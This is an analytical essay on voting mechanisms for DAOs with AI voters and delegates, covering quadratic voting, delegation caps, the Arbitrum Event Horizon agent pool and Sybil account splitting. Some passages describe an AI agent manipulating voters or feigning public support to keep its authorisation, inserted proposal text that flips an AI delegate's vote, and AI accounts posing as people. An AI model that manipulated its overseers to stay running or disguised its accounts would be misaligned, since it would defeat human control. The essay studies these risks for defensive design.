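In *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance*, Beccuti and Schneider (2026) look for a payment rule that rewards informed votes. Both work at the Cardano Foundation, which supports a blockchain whose token holders can assign their votes to delegates. In their model, delegates decide how much to spend on research before they vote to accept or reject a proposal. Without research, a delegate's private signal is right half the time. More research makes the signal more accurate, up to 100%, and attracts more voting weight to the delegate.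 Delegates care only about money, not the outcome, and cannot abstain.

Unless both options start out equally likely to be right, no payment rule can make sincere voting strictly the best choice for every combination of research efforts. Suppose everyone starts out 70% sure that a proposal is good. All delegates except one do so little research that an unfavourable signal would not change their minds, so they vote to accept the proposal whatever they find. The remaining delegate has done enough research that, after an unfavourable signal, they would sincerely vote to reject it.

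The blockchain can't be used to check whether the proposal is good, so payments can depend only on voting weights and on who was on the winning side. The well-informed delegate therefore expects one amount for accepting and another for rejecting, whatever the signal was. To encourage the delegate to follow the signal, accepting would have to pay more after a favourable signal and rejecting more after an unfavourable one. Those expected amounts can't meet both conditions, so the best rule pays the same for either vote. An organisation that could later check whether the proposal was good could avoid this problem by paying for correct votes.

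A rule may still work when delegates do equal amounts of research. Beccuti and Schneider compare two ways of dividing a fixed budget. Proportional sharing pays delegates according to their voting weight, however they vote, so they neither gain nor lose by voting sincerely. Under the conditional rule, only delegates on the winning side share the budget, and only if they are also a majority by head count. Without the head-count requirement, a delegate with 60% of the weight could outvote four delegates with 10% each and take the whole budget.

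If all delegates do the same amount of research and the others vote sincerely, the conditional rule makes voting sincerely strictly the best choice for each delegate. The others' votes tend to match the truth, so the option a delegate believes is right is also the one most likely to win. In an example with three delegates and equally likely options, proportional sharing leads to a correct decision 86.2% of the time. With the same budget, the conditional rule has an equilibrium in which delegates do more research and 91.2% of decisions are correct.

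But the conditional rule also has bad equilibria. In one, all delegates accept every proposal regardless of their signals, because anyone who dissents receives nothing. In another, the three delegates do the same research as in the good equilibrium but all vote against their own signals. They earn exactly as much and are wrong 91.2% of the time. The lower-effort outcome is also an equilibrium under the conditional rule, and the delegates have a reason to prefer it. On a budget of 1.2, it leaves each of them with 0.133 after costs, compared with 0.083 in the more accurate equilibrium.

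A fixed budget also limits how accurate a large committee can be. Let $B$ now stand for the budget, and let $a/2$ be the cost of making one delegate's signal perfectly accurate. If $2n+1$ delegates all do the same amount of research and the two options start out equally likely, the chance of a correct decision is at most

$$\frac12+\frac{B}{a}\binom{2n}{n}\frac{1}{4^n}$$

For 101 delegates, the last two factors come to 0.080, the chance that a given voter among 101 is decisive. With the budget from the example ($B/a$ = 1.2), the delegates could be right at most 60% of the time. The organisation could pay a few delegates to do all the research, but that would concentrate power, which a party limit is meant to prevent.

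These results were proved for delegates in general, and applying them to a mixed electorate raises several problems. AI delegates can probably do research more cheaply, which would stretch the budget. But they would then also do more research than people, and Beccuti and Schneider show that when efforts differ, sincere voting may not be the best choice under the conditional rule. The model also assumes independent errors. If many AI delegates run on one model, paying delegates for agreeing with the majority could reward shared errors and leave less money for people. An operator with millions of dollars at stake would also care which side wins. Finally, if votes are visible before the deadline, delegates can skip the research and copy the leading side.

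### Buying votes at a quadratic price

An organisation can charge people for extra votes, so that those who care more have more say. Under quadratic voting, $v$ votes cost $v^2$, so one vote costs 1, two cost 4 and ten cost 100.

Suppose each extra vote has a chance $p$ of changing the outcome, and a voter values the better outcome at $U$ more than the other. Buying $v$ votes brings an expected benefit of $pUv$ at a cost of $v^2$. The voter gains most where one more vote adds as much benefit as cost:

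$$pU = 2v \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = \frac{pU}{2}$$

If $p$ is the same for everyone, people buy votes in proportion to how much they care, and the side with more total value at stake wins. Suppose a plan would benefit three members by $1,000 each and cost a fourth member $4,000. With $p$ = 0.01, each supporter buys 5 votes and the opponent buys 20, so the plan fails. With five supporters, it passes by 25 votes to 20. Both results maximise total value. An ordinary majority vote would pass the plan in both cases.

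Lalley and Weyl prove in *Quadratic Voting* (2018) that only a quadratic price gives the right result for every set of values, as long as voters agree on $p$. Suppose one opponent's stake is four times each supporter's. If $v$ votes cost $v^3$, voters buy votes in proportion to the square root of their stakes, so the opponent buys only twice as many votes as each supporter, and the plan passes even with three supporters. If the price is $v^{1.5}$, the opponent buys 16 times as many votes as each supporter and defeats the plan even with five supporters. As the price becomes linear, the voter with the strongest feelings decides the outcome alone.

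When voters pay with money, the result favours those who can afford to spend more. Lalley and Weyl therefore suggest giving everyone the same number of "voice credits" to spend across many decisions. Low turnout is still a problem under this system. If 80 people and 20 AI voters receive 100 credits each, the AI voters hold 20% of the credits. If each person spends 4 credits on a proposal, for 2 votes, and each AI voter spends all 100, for 10 votes, the people cast 160 votes and the AI voters cast 200.

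#### When people and AI voters estimate their influence differently

The efficiency result requires voters to agree on $p$, a condition that *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) also states. Their shared estimate doesn't have to be accurate. If everyone overestimates $p$ by the same factor, they all buy too many votes, but the efficient side still wins.

Suppose a proposal would cost each of 80 people $100 and earn $200 for the owner of each of 20 AI voters. The people would together lose $8,000 and the owners would gain $4,000, so the proposal should fail. If everyone estimates $p$ at 0.01, each person buys half a vote and each AI voter buys one, and the proposal fails by 40 votes to 20. If the people instead estimate $p$ at 0.004 while the AI voters still estimate it at 0.01, the people buy only 16 votes and the proposal passes. The AI voters win whenever their estimate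 of $p$ is more than twice the people's.

Voters' estimates of $p$ seem likely to differ, because an AI agent can estimate it from past votes, while most people will guess, and some will overestimate it. On a public blockchain, an agent can also watch the running total, buying no votes when the result is clear and many when it is close. An organisation could hide the total until voting closes and publish one estimate of $p$ for everyone, although an AI voter might still work out a better one.

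Even when all voters reason perfectly, $p$ is not exactly the same for each of them. In *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2014) analyse voters whose stakes are drawn independently from a range that everyone knows. They prove that $p$ is nearly the same for almost all voters in a large electorate, and that the expected loss of value shrinks to zero as the electorate grows. The exceptions are rare "extremists" who strongly favour the side that would otherwise lose and buy enough votes to overturn the result alone.

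They can do so because most voters buy very few votes. If one side has more at stake on average, its vote total stays roughly constant as the electorate grows, at a level where the strongest expected opponent would barely find it worthwhile to overturn the result. If that opponent would pay up to $10,000, the total settles near 100 votes, because outvoting 100 votes costs about $10,000. With 1,000 members, each buys a tenth of a vote for one cent. An AI operator with $20,000 at stake could buy just over 100 votes and win, even if the members together valued the outcome at far more. The theorem rules this out by assuming that every stake lies within the known range, which a designer can't take for granted when a large operator takes part.

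In *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, Weyl (2015) uses approximations to study collusion and less rational voters, and concludes that both usually reduce efficiency, but only slightly in plausible cases. Lalley and Weyl cite laboratory experiments in which people also bought votes roughly in proportion to their stakes, but they advise against using quadratic voting in politics or corporate governance before smaller trials.

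Evidence from real organisations is more limited. Rossello, Balietti and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 230,000 votes on decentralised finance platforms and found that voters who opposed the status quo would pay significantly more for voting power. In *Aligning AI with Public Values* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2025), 114 people voted on how an AI model should interpret political videos. Quadratic voting strengthened participants' sense of political equality, but that is weak evidence about whether the decisions were better.

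#### When better-informed voters stay out

Quadratic voting is designed for people who want different things. It can do worse when voters share a goal but have different information, as Benhaim, Falk and Tsoukalas (2025) show in *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance*. The rising price of each extra vote discourages well-informed voters from buying enough votes to express what they know.

Their simplest model has two voters who both want the right decision. Suppose an AI voter is right 90% of the time and a person 75% of the time, a correct decision is worth 20 to each, and a tie always leads to the wrong decision. If the person has already bought one vote, the AI voter needs two votes to outvote the person. Buying them would raise the chance of a correct decision by 15 percentage points, which is worth 3 to the AI voter. Two votes cost 2 at a linear price but 4 at a quadratic price.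 With quadratic pricing, it is therefore an equilibrium for the person to vote and the better-informed AI voter to abstain.

Benhaim and colleagues extend the result to a rule under which ties preserve the status quo, but they appear to overlook one option. If the status quo is right half the time, the AI voter can raise the chance of a correct decision to 82.5% by buying a single vote. The improvement is worth 1.5 and the vote costs 1, so abstaining is no longer an equilibrium under this rule.

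A designer who distrusts the AI voter's aims may want a voting cost that keeps it from overruling people. But if the AI and the people share the same aims, that cost wastes the AI's knowledge. The choice of voting rule therefore depends on whether members are settling a conflict of interest or trying to establish a fact.

### A vote in which only people contribute

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) gives the AI system no vote, which avoids the difference in voting costs between people and AI systems. In its mechanism, people decide whether an AI agent may keep running. Only verified humans receive the currency used for contributions, and each can contribute either to authorise the agent or to halt it. This makes τ zero in the earlier condition.

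Each side's score is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions:

$$S=\left(\sum_j \sqrt{c_j}\right)^2$$

Five supporters who give 4 each score $(5\times2)^2 = 100$. One objector who gives 36 scores only 36, so the supporters win although they gave 20 in total. (Anyone who could split a contribution among several accounts would score more, so the formula depends on reliable identity checks.)

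The score uses the same square roots as quadratic voting but can lead to the opposite decision. Suppose each person's contribution equals what the outcome is worth to them. Under quadratic voting, people would buy votes in proportion to these values, and the objector would win by 36 to 20. Under the mechanism of Chandra and colleagues, people may contribute as much as the full value, and the square root reduces the weight of the large contribution. The agent runs even though it does more harm than good in total, because the mechanism is meant to reward broad support.

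The minimum backing and the margin described earlier apply to these scores, but an agent needs a smaller lead to continue running than to start. If starting requires a lead of 40 and continuing requires 20, five supporters can start the agent with a lead of 64. If one of them leaves, the lead falls to 28, and the agent may continue but could not have started with that lead. The lead also determines how much computing the agent receives, up to a ceiling that safety evaluators set separately. The hardware enforces this budget through a signed licence and stops when the budget runs out.

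Chandra and colleagues prove that people whom the agent harms never gain by contributing to its authorisation. People who benefit have no reason to contribute to halting it if the agent is worth at least as much to them as their contribution plus the bonus they would receive if authorisation failed. If it is worth less than that, they might prefer to collect the bonus. Contributing early is also at least as good as waiting, if others don't react to the timing.

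Chandra and colleagues' main theorem is that an equilibrium exists in which the agent runs exactly when its supporters' highest possible score meets the minimum and exceeds the objectors' highest possible score by the required lead. This relies on the stronger assumptions that everyone knows what the agent is worth to everyone else and that people are willing to contribute up to that value. They take the second assumption from earlier work on funding public projects and do not prove it for their own mechanism. The theorem also applies only to equilibria that no coalition would want to upset, which excludes the one where everybody abstains. They also assume that the human participants are distinct people.

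The model leaves out the effort of learning about the agent, so it doesn't predict who will take part. Low turnout would distort the result badly, because when contributors give equal amounts, a side's score grows with the square of their number. If nine objectors each give 4, their score is 324, but if only three of them take part, it falls to 36. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that low or unrepresentative participation weakens the guarantees.

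The agent can also influence the result without a vote, by persuading people, creating the appearance of public support or behaving especially well towards those who decide its budget. If it won over three more people who gave 4 each, its supporters' score would rise from 100 to 256. Chandra and colleagues propose partial safeguards, such as basing compensation for harm on verified outcomes instead of public opinion, but they call the agent's manipulation of voters the central open problem.

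## Limiting the votes an AI delegate can gather

A member who has no time to read proposals can assign their vote to a delegate instead of abstaining. Delegation can defeat a limit on how many votes each member holds. Suppose a DAO has 5,000 members with one vote each, and 2,000 of them choose the same AI delegate. Each member holds only 0.02% of the votes, but the delegate can cast 40% of them. If only 1,000 of the other members vote, the delegate casts two thirds of the votes counted. A party limit therefore has to count the votes a delegate casts for others as well as those it owns.

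### Votes that delegates can pass on

*Liquid Democracy*, by Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia, analyses a system in which each voter either votes directly or delegates, and a delegate may pass on their own vote and all the votes they have received. If Ana delegates to Ben and Ben delegates to Carla, Carla casts three votes. If Carla then delegates to an AI system, the AI system casts all three, although Ana and Ben both chose a person. A designer could avoid this by letting voters forbid their delegates to pass votes on to AI systems.

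A single delegate can quickly gather many votes in such a system. The German Pirate Party adopted liquid democracy in 2010, and a linguistics professor received so many delegations that, according to Der Spiegel, his "vote was like a decree". Kahng and colleagues also cite a study of the party's data that found members with many delegated votes used them reasonably. An AI delegate can attract votes in the same way, and unlike the professor, it can read every proposal on behalf of thousands of members.

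### An accurate delegate can make decisions worse

Suppose an AI delegate is right 80% of the time, while 100 members are each independently right two thirds of the time. Every member would improve their own vote by delegating it. But if they all delegate, the group is right only 80% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% if they all vote directly. Even seven members voting directly would do better than the delegate, since they would be right 83% of the time.

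The table shows how the group's accuracy changes as the delegate gathers votes, first for these members and then for members who are barely better than a coin toss. The delegate has one vote of its own, and a majority of the 101 votes decides.

| Votes the delegate casts | Group accuracy if members are right two thirds of the time | If members are right 52% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.9% | 68% |
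| 10 | 99.7% | 79% |
| 20 | 96% | 80% |
| 30 | 84% | 80% |
| 40 or more | 80% | 80% |

A delegate with 40 votes nearly always decides the outcome, so when the delegate is wrong, the group nearly always is too. A cap of 10 votes does almost no harm to well-informed members and still gives poorly informed members most of the benefit of delegating.

Kahng and colleagues set two requirements for a delegation rule. "Positive gain" means that, for every large enough number of voters, there is some electorate where delegation raises the chance of a correct decision by at least a fixed amount. "Do no harm" means that any loss compared with direct voting shrinks to zero as the electorate grows, whoever the voters are. A rule is "local" if each voter decides whether and to whom to delegate based only on whom they know and which of those people are more accurate than they are. They prove that no local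 rule meets both requirements, even if people delegate only to voters who are more accurate by a set margin.

The proof turns a rule's helpfulness against it:

1. If a rule ever helps, it must make some voter delegate with positive probability. Suppose this voter knows $m$ people and $k$ of them are more accurate.
2. Build a large electorate in which many voters are in exactly this position, and the $k$ more accurate people are the same for all of them. A local rule cannot tell the difference, so a fixed fraction of these voters delegate to the same $k$ people.
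3. Add enough other voters to make direct voting almost certain to succeed, but by a margin smaller than the number of correct votes that delegation removes.
4. If all $k$ delegates are wrong, the group is now wrong too. When each delegate is right with probability $p$, this happens with probability $(1-p)^k$, however large the electorate becomes.

If two delegates are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the probability that both are wrong is 4%. Two AI delegates that run on the same model would share many of their errors, so the probability could be close to 20%.

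The theorem depends only on how accurate voters are, so it holds for both human and AI delegates. It also shows why advice such as "delegate only to someone better informed" is not enough, because a member can follow it without knowing how many others have chosen the same delegate.

A central program with access to all the delegations can avoid this problem. Kahng and colleagues describe one called GreedyCap. It finds the voter whom the most people could delegate to, assigns that voter delegations up to a cap, sets aside the voter and those delegators, and repeats with everyone else. They prove it meets both requirements if no voter is almost always right or almost always wrong, and if the cap grows with the number of voters $n$ but more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}$.

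For a million voters, $\sqrt{\log n}$ is about 3.7. But the theorem describes what happens as the electorate grows without limit, so it does not mean that a DAO with a million members should cap each delegate at three votes. A calculation like the one in the table is a better way to choose the cap.

A DAO's software can enforce a cap by refusing further delegations once a delegate reaches it. Members who are turned away may not vote at all, so it helps to ask them for a second choice. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) finds that a second choice greatly reduces concentration even without a cap. When each person who delegates names one candidate at random, the largest number of votes that anyone gathers grows at least as fast as some power of $n$, the number of voters. When each person names two and a program picks between them, it grows only like $\log\log n$. Allowing a third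 choice adds little. Two choices spread power less if both are AI systems with the same operator, so a DAO might require members to name delegates from different parties.

### Whether members would delegate too much

*In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) argues that the impossibility theorem relies on unrealistic electorates. In its models, voters may delegate to anyone, not only to people they know. In the simplest model, every voter is equally likely to delegate, and those who do choose at random among more accurate voters. In another, less accurate voters delegate more often but choose anyone at random. In the third, voters tend to choose more accurate delegates but don't always do so. In all three, the largest delegate's share of the votes almost certainly shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows, while average accuracy improves. Delegation then meets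 probabilistic versions of both requirements without a cap.

These models fit a community where people choose among many delegates. They fit much less well if an AI delegate is the default in a voting app. If 30% of members accept the default, the delegate has 30% of the votes however large the electorate is, a concentration that Halpern and colleagues' proofs must rule out.

People also delegated too much in experiments where they knew who the experts were. *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) first proves that some delegation can help. If voters share a goal, know who the experts are and differ in accuracy, there is an equilibrium with some delegation in which the group is right more often than if everyone votes. This holds for any finite electorate with at least two non-experts. But delegation has to be rare, because each delegated vote removes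 a piece of independent evidence.

In a laboratory test, participants delegated two to three times as often as this equilibrium predicts. In three of four comparisons, groups with delegation did worse than groups in which everyone voted, though the differences were not statistically significant. Mooers and colleagues then resampled their 240 group decisions 100,000 times. When the two methods gave different answers, voting by everyone was right more than two thirds of the time.

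A second, online experiment replaced the stated probabilities with a visual task. Participants watched moving dots for one second and judged whether the dots were drifting left or right. They could delegate their votes to people whose recent scores were in the top fifth. They again delegated far more often than participants in a parallel treatment abstained, and the groups did worse than if everyone had voted.

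Mooers and colleagues suggest that participants compare themselves with the expert and overlook everyone else. If only two people are involved, someone who is right 55% of the time should defer to someone who is right 70% of the time. A developer who advertises an AI delegate's accuracy would encourage the same comparison, so over-delegation may well be worse with AI delegates, although neither experiment included one.

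Abstention worked better than delegation. In the resampled laboratory decisions, when abstention led to a different answer from voting by everyone, it was right almost two thirds of the time. It also gives a popular AI delegate no extra votes, because no one else casts an abstaining member's vote. If members mainly want to avoid casting uninformed votes, a designer could therefore offer abstention and restrict delegation.

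The case for delegation is stronger when few people would otherwise vote. If only five of the 100 members in the example voted, their majority would be right 79% of the time, about as often as the AI delegate. *Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes* (Cohensius, Manor and colleagues, 2016) studies electorates where most people are inactive and assign their votes to the active voter with the closest views. When the group chooses a number by taking the median, this delegation never moves the result further from what the whole population wants. Across many separate yes-or-no questions, it leads to a "dictatorship of the best expert", which improves accuracy when there are few active voters but also gives one voter control.

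Average accuracy can be a poor guide for choosing a delegate, even when no delegate gathers many votes. Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid democracy under vote correlation*, consider members who delegate before some public information arrives, such as a security audit that may be misleading. Suppose 101 members are each right 60% of the time whatever the audit says. Each could delegate to a separate AI system that is right 95% of the time after a sound audit and 35% of the time after a misleading one. If both kinds of audit are equally likely, the AI systems are right 65% of the time on average and seem the better choice.

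The majority of the AI systems is almost certainly right when the audit is sound and almost certainly wrong when it is misleading. The group is therefore right about half the time, compared with 98% if the members vote themselves. Gilbert and colleagues' safest rule allows delegation only to someone who is more accurate than the delegator by a set margin in both situations. A looser rule accepts a delegate who is slightly worse in one situation, but they show that it can guarantee better decisions only with separate limits on the concentration of votes. A designer should therefore test a proposed AI delegate on misleading documents as well as ordinary ones, and score the two separately.

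### The Event Horizon pool in Arbitrum DAO

Arbitrum DAO governs a blockchain network through votes weighted by ARB tokens. In September 2024 it agreed to delegate 7,000,000 ARB from its treasury for one year to a pool run by the team Event Horizon. The aim was to give people with few tokens a meaningful say by letting them join the pool for free and vote on how to use the treasury's voting power. According to the original proposal, reproduced on the voting app Goverland, the pool always uses all of its votes, so each participant has more influence when fewer take part.

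The pool was also "winner take all", as Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]* acknowledges. Whichever option led inside the pool received all 7,000,000 votes. With 18 people voting, a typical turnout in December 2024, ten of them could direct all the votes. According to *Event Horizon Proposal Review*, an oversight committee could only force the pool to abstain, and three of the committee's five members had to act in the about 24 hours between the end of the pool's vote and the end of the DAO's.

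Event Horizon had hoped for a few thousand voters, but in its updates to the DAO it reported an average of only 10 to 15 per proposal in the first six months (Event Horizon, 2024). It concluded that people wanted influence but not the work of reading proposals and forum debates, and introduced AI agents that vote according to their owners' stated preferences. Owners could see how their agent planned to vote and tell it to vote differently. Within two weeks, the number of voters rose to about 150, each directing roughly 43,000 ARB. An owner had only to answer a few questions to rank around 65th among the DAO's largest voters.

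Some members objected that the DAO had never approved this change. One argued that the programme was supposed to empower people who had something to say, not to let agents vote for people who weren't interested. Event Horizon replied that telling an agent to vote yes is no different from pressing a button. After someone used fake accounts in the pool, Event Horizon offered to abstain whenever a vote was contentious and its block was likely to decide the result. If it could predict such votes perfectly, the pool would have no influence, but lending it 7,000,000 votes would then do little except raise turnout.

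In May 2025 the pool was the DAO's 19th-largest delegate. That month L2BEAT, an organisation that votes in the DAO, called for a formal decision in its *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*. The options were to keep the pool's 7,000,000 ARB, cut it to 100,000, or withdraw it all. L2BEAT argued that a pool with 100,000 ARB would still be a meaningful delegate but could not swing a vote decisively. Event Horizon supported the proposal.

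The main argument against the cut was that it would make the quorum harder to reach. Arbitrum was already struggling to reach it and was considering lowering it from 5% to 4.5%. One delegate calculated that removing 7,000,000 reliable votes would cancel about a quarter of the benefit of the lower quorum. Others thought the cut too deep and wanted an option of 500,000 or 1,000,000 ARB. The DAO faced a trade-off because a small group in the pool could control the same votes that helped it reach its quorum.

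Delegates who wanted to cut the pool's voting power gave several reasons in the discussion of the *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*. Many said that consent should be sought again for a new purpose. SEEDGov asked who controlled the 187 active agents, given that barely 18 people had voted in December. FranklinDAO voted to withdraw everything and suggested dividing the tokens among active delegates, with at most 500,000 ARB each. Using the full 7,000,000 ARB under that cap would have taken at least 14 delegates.

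The pool also voted on its own future, with 189 votes for the cut to 100,000 ARB, 25 for no change, 3 for full withdrawal and 1 abstention. This shows that AI agents can vote to reduce their own power. It is weak evidence of what their owners wanted, because the agents took forum discussions into account, and L2BEAT and Event Horizon had both publicly backed the proposal.

The cut to 100,000 ARB received the most votes in the DAO-wide vote, in which more than 3% of the votable supply took part. According to a later update on the *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, the committee holding the tokens then began returning 6,900,000 ARB to the treasury. The pool lost 98.6% of the voting power the DAO had lent it. If it still had 218 voters, each voter's share would have fallen from about 32,000 ARB to about 460.

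The agents kept voting at first. According to Goverland, in October 2025 the pool split 254 to 40, with 84 abstentions, on a new way of calculating the quorum, and in November it cast 366 votes on another Arbitrum proposal. Both turnouts were higher than in the vote on the cut. People who weigh the effort of voting against their influence would probably have lost interest, but an agent can keep voting without its owner doing anything.

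The DAO responded eight months after the delegation by, in effect, capping one delegate. A cap in the original rules would have limited the pool's power from the start, whatever happened to its turnout or purpose. Splitting the pool's votes in proportion to its members' choices would also have helped. If 187 agents had divided 94 to 93, the winning side would then have had a net advantage of about 37,000 ARB instead of 7,000,000. Event Horizon later proposed software that could split the votes this way.

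### One shared delegate or one for each member

The operator of a shared AI delegate is a single party. Shareholder voting may be moving towards such delegates. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, the political scientist Andrew Hall describes reports that JPMorgan is replacing human voting advisers with an AI system for $7 trillion in client assets. Two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, now control more than 90% of the market for voting advice, and research Hall cites suggests that an ISS recommendation may shift a vote by 20 percentage points. Replacing these firms with a few AI systems would change who has this power but might not spread it more widely.

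Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, and the Near Foundation, which supports the NEAR blockchain, have proposed giving each voter a personal AI delegate instead. Each delegate would learn its voter's values and cast only that voter's vote, so a cap on votes per delegate would never apply.

Hall built such a delegate for himself and tested it on a politically charged shareholder proposal at Microsoft. It recommended the vote he would have cast, for the reasons he would have given. But when he added misleading text to the proposal, the delegate changed its recommendation. He also built a version that followed ISS's principles and tried it on 35 real shareholder proposals. With the right instructions, it agreed with ISS more than 90% of the time, though small changes in the wording of those instructions noticeably changed the rate. This version was harder to sway than one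 without such instructions, but Hall still reversed its position on one controversial proposal by adding a section to the proposal's text. This was one person's informal trial, so it shows that such delegates can fail in these ways but not how often they would.

Event Horizon argues that 1,000 agents that represent their owners with 95% accuracy are clearly better than ten people who represent themselves perfectly. Whether this is true depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose 540 of 1,000 members favour a proposal. If ten members chosen at random vote and a coin toss settles ties, the proposal passes only about 60% of the time. If 1,000 agents vote and 5% of them err independently, about 536 vote in favour and the proposal almost always passes. But if 50 agents err and all of them represent supporters, only 490 vote in favour and the proposal fails.

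When all the agents run on one model, their errors could realistically lean in one direction, since copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Such errors also give power to whoever writes the proposal. If 600 of 1,000 members oppose it, wording that sways a quarter of those members' delegates raises the votes in favor from 400 to 550, a majority. With a shared delegate, the same wording would either fail completely or win every vote. Personal delegates therefore make the outcome depend less on chance, but the proposal's writer can still use wording to win votes from members who oppose it.

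Even without errors or manipulation, a member's instructions won't cover every proposal. The model then has to fill the gap with its own judgement, and it may do so in the same way for every member. Let $g$ be the fraction of votes that depend on this judgement. If it does, these votes form a bloc, and the earlier formulas for an AI bloc apply with $g$ in place of τ. For a simple majority vote, they give these ranges:

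| Votes left to the model's judgement | Support among the other votes at which the model decides |
|---|---|
| 5% | 47.4% to 52.6% |
| 10% | 44.4% to 55.6% |
| 20% | 37.5% to 62.5% |
| One third | 25% to 75% |
| Half | Any level |

Personal delegates that run on one model therefore disperse power only to the extent that members' instructions determine their votes. In Event Horizon, instructions alone made only subtle differences to the agents' reasoning, which suggests that this extent may be small. It describes the lack of differentiation between agents as one of the greatest limitations of the approach, and proposes training the models further to address it.

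A designer can estimate $g$ by giving the same instructions to delegates on several models and counting how many votes change. If switching models changes 20% of the votes, the members' instructions did not settle those votes, and the party limit should count them together. The test misses cases where all the models share the same bias. Using several providers would make such a bloc smaller. Several Arbitrum delegates asked for this because they feared a single provider could capture the DAO's AI voting. But different models still share some errors, so four providers with a quarter of the members each may not act as four independent parties.

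A delegate could also abstain, or ask its owner, when its instructions don't clearly cover a proposal. This removes the common default from the count and shows members where their instructions are incomplete. Turnout would fall, however. The model would also still have to judge which instructions are clear enough, and the organisation would need to check that judgement too.

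## Enforcing the limit against hidden accounts and bought votes

Limits on the AI share of votes and on each party's share apply to whoever controls the accounts, so an organisation can't enforce them just by adding up each account's votes. It also has to know which accounts AI systems use and which accounts the same person or firm controls. A DAO usually starts out knowing neither, because blockchain users transact through pseudonymous addresses instead of accounts tied to verified identities, as *Slaying the Dragon* explains.

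Xia and colleagues' proposed bound on AI influence relies on unique identities, which no current standard guarantees. They ban two agents from sharing an identifier, but an operator can comply while running 20 agents under 20 identifiers. They call preventing this the harder half of the problem. Identity checks for people rely on a person's body or social ties, whereas an operator can copy an agent at almost no cost.

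Proposed ways to establish that an agent is unique include a fingerprint of its model, a statement from its operator and a deposit. A fingerprint would treat 1,000 members' personal delegates as one voter if they all ran on the same model. An operator's statement is reliable only if the operator is honest, and a deposit limits the number of accounts only for those who can't afford more.

### What extra accounts gain under each rule

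In account splitting, also called a Sybil attack, one party poses as several voters. How much that party gains depends on the voting rule.

| Rule | With one account | With several accounts |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per account | 1 vote | 10 accounts have 10 votes |
| One vote per token, no cap | 300 tokens give 300 votes | 3 accounts still have 300 votes |
| One vote per token, at most 100 votes per account | 300 tokens give 100 votes | 3 accounts have 300 votes |
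| Quadratic voting | 100 votes cost 10,000 | 10 accounts buy 100 votes for 1,000 |
| Quadratic funding | A contribution of 36 scores 36 | 4 accounts giving 9 each score 144 |

A cap on each account fails completely, because a large holder can divide the tokens among enough accounts to keep each one under the cap. Splitting gains a holder nothing under one token, one vote without a cap, which *Slaying the Dragon* describes as the most common scheme in DAOs, but only because that scheme doesn't limit large holders. Any rule that gives large holders less than a proportional say also gives them a reason to pose as several small holders.

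Under quadratic voting, a party that spreads $v$ votes evenly over $m$ accounts pays

$$m\left(\frac{v}{m}\right)^2=\frac{v^2}{m}$$

so the price falls in proportion to the number of accounts. In the earlier example, an opponent who bought 20 votes lost to five supporters who bought 25 between them. With a second account, the opponent would buy 20 votes in each and win by 40 to 25, although the plan would do more good than harm. Handing out free voice credits makes this worse, since every new account comes with its own credits.

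Splitting a contribution $c$ evenly over $m$ accounts multiplies its quadratic-funding score by $m$, because $(m\sqrt{c/m})^2 = mc$. In the example of Chandra and colleagues, five supporters who give 4 each score 100 and beat an objector who gives 36. If the objector gives 9 from each of four accounts, the score is $(4\times3)^2 = 144$ and the objector wins without spending more. Two accounts of 18 would score 72, enough to stop the agent from starting if it needed a lead of 40. If each supporter also split, giving 2 from each of two accounts, their score would double to 200, and the result would depend on who had opened more accounts.

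Splitting can also defeat the limits on AI voters as a class. Under the earlier rule that caps their combined weight at 20% of the total, 60 registered AI systems share 20 votes alongside 80 people. If an operator passes off 20 new AI accounts as people, the organisation counts 100 people and raises the AI systems' allowance to 25 votes. Including the hidden accounts, AI systems then hold 45 of 125 votes, or 36%. Requiring a separate human majority has the same weakness. If all 20 AI systems in the assembly of 100 passed as people, a proposal would again need only 31 human supporters.

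### Rules that nobody can exploit

A designer who can't check identities might look for a voting rule under which extra accounts are useless. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) identifies every such rule that treats all options alike. Under these rules, no voter ever gains by staying away or by casting additional votes, whether or not they match the first.

When there are two options, A and B, another vote for A can't lower A's chance of winning, or one of A's supporters would do better to stay home. If A already has a vote, another one can't raise A's chance either, or A's supporter would open a second account. So once A has one vote, further votes for A change nothing, and the same is true of B. A vote of 99 to 1 must therefore have the same result as a vote of 1 to 1, which is a coin toss because the rule treats both options alike.

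Conitzer proved that when there are more options, every such rule picks one at random with some fixed probability, which may be zero. Otherwise it draws two options at random and picks the one that every voter prefers, or tosses a coin if voters disagree. Suppose 100 voters all rank A first, ahead of B and C. When the rule draws two options, A wins unless the pair is B and C, so A wins at most two thirds of the time overall.

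Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, show that weakening the requirement doesn't help much. Even if extra ballots can only be exact copies of the voter's own, no rule that avoids chance can make the copies useless, ensure that voting never hurts the voter and treat all options alike. A designer could give up equal treatment and favour the status quo. Bonifacio and Fioravanti also cite a result by Fioravanti and Massó about choosing items from a list when voters judge each item on its own merits. The surviving rules adopt an item if a single voter wants it, or only if every voter does. In a mixed electorate, one AI account could pass any item under the first rule or block any item under the second.

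These theorems assume that extra accounts are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, let each additional vote cost $c$, measured as a fraction of what the voter gains if the preferred option wins. For two options, they find the rule that follows the majority as closely as possible without rewarding extra accounts. If A has $a$ votes and B has $b$, with $a \ge b \ge 1$, A wins with probability

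$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac12+c\,(a-b)\right\}$$

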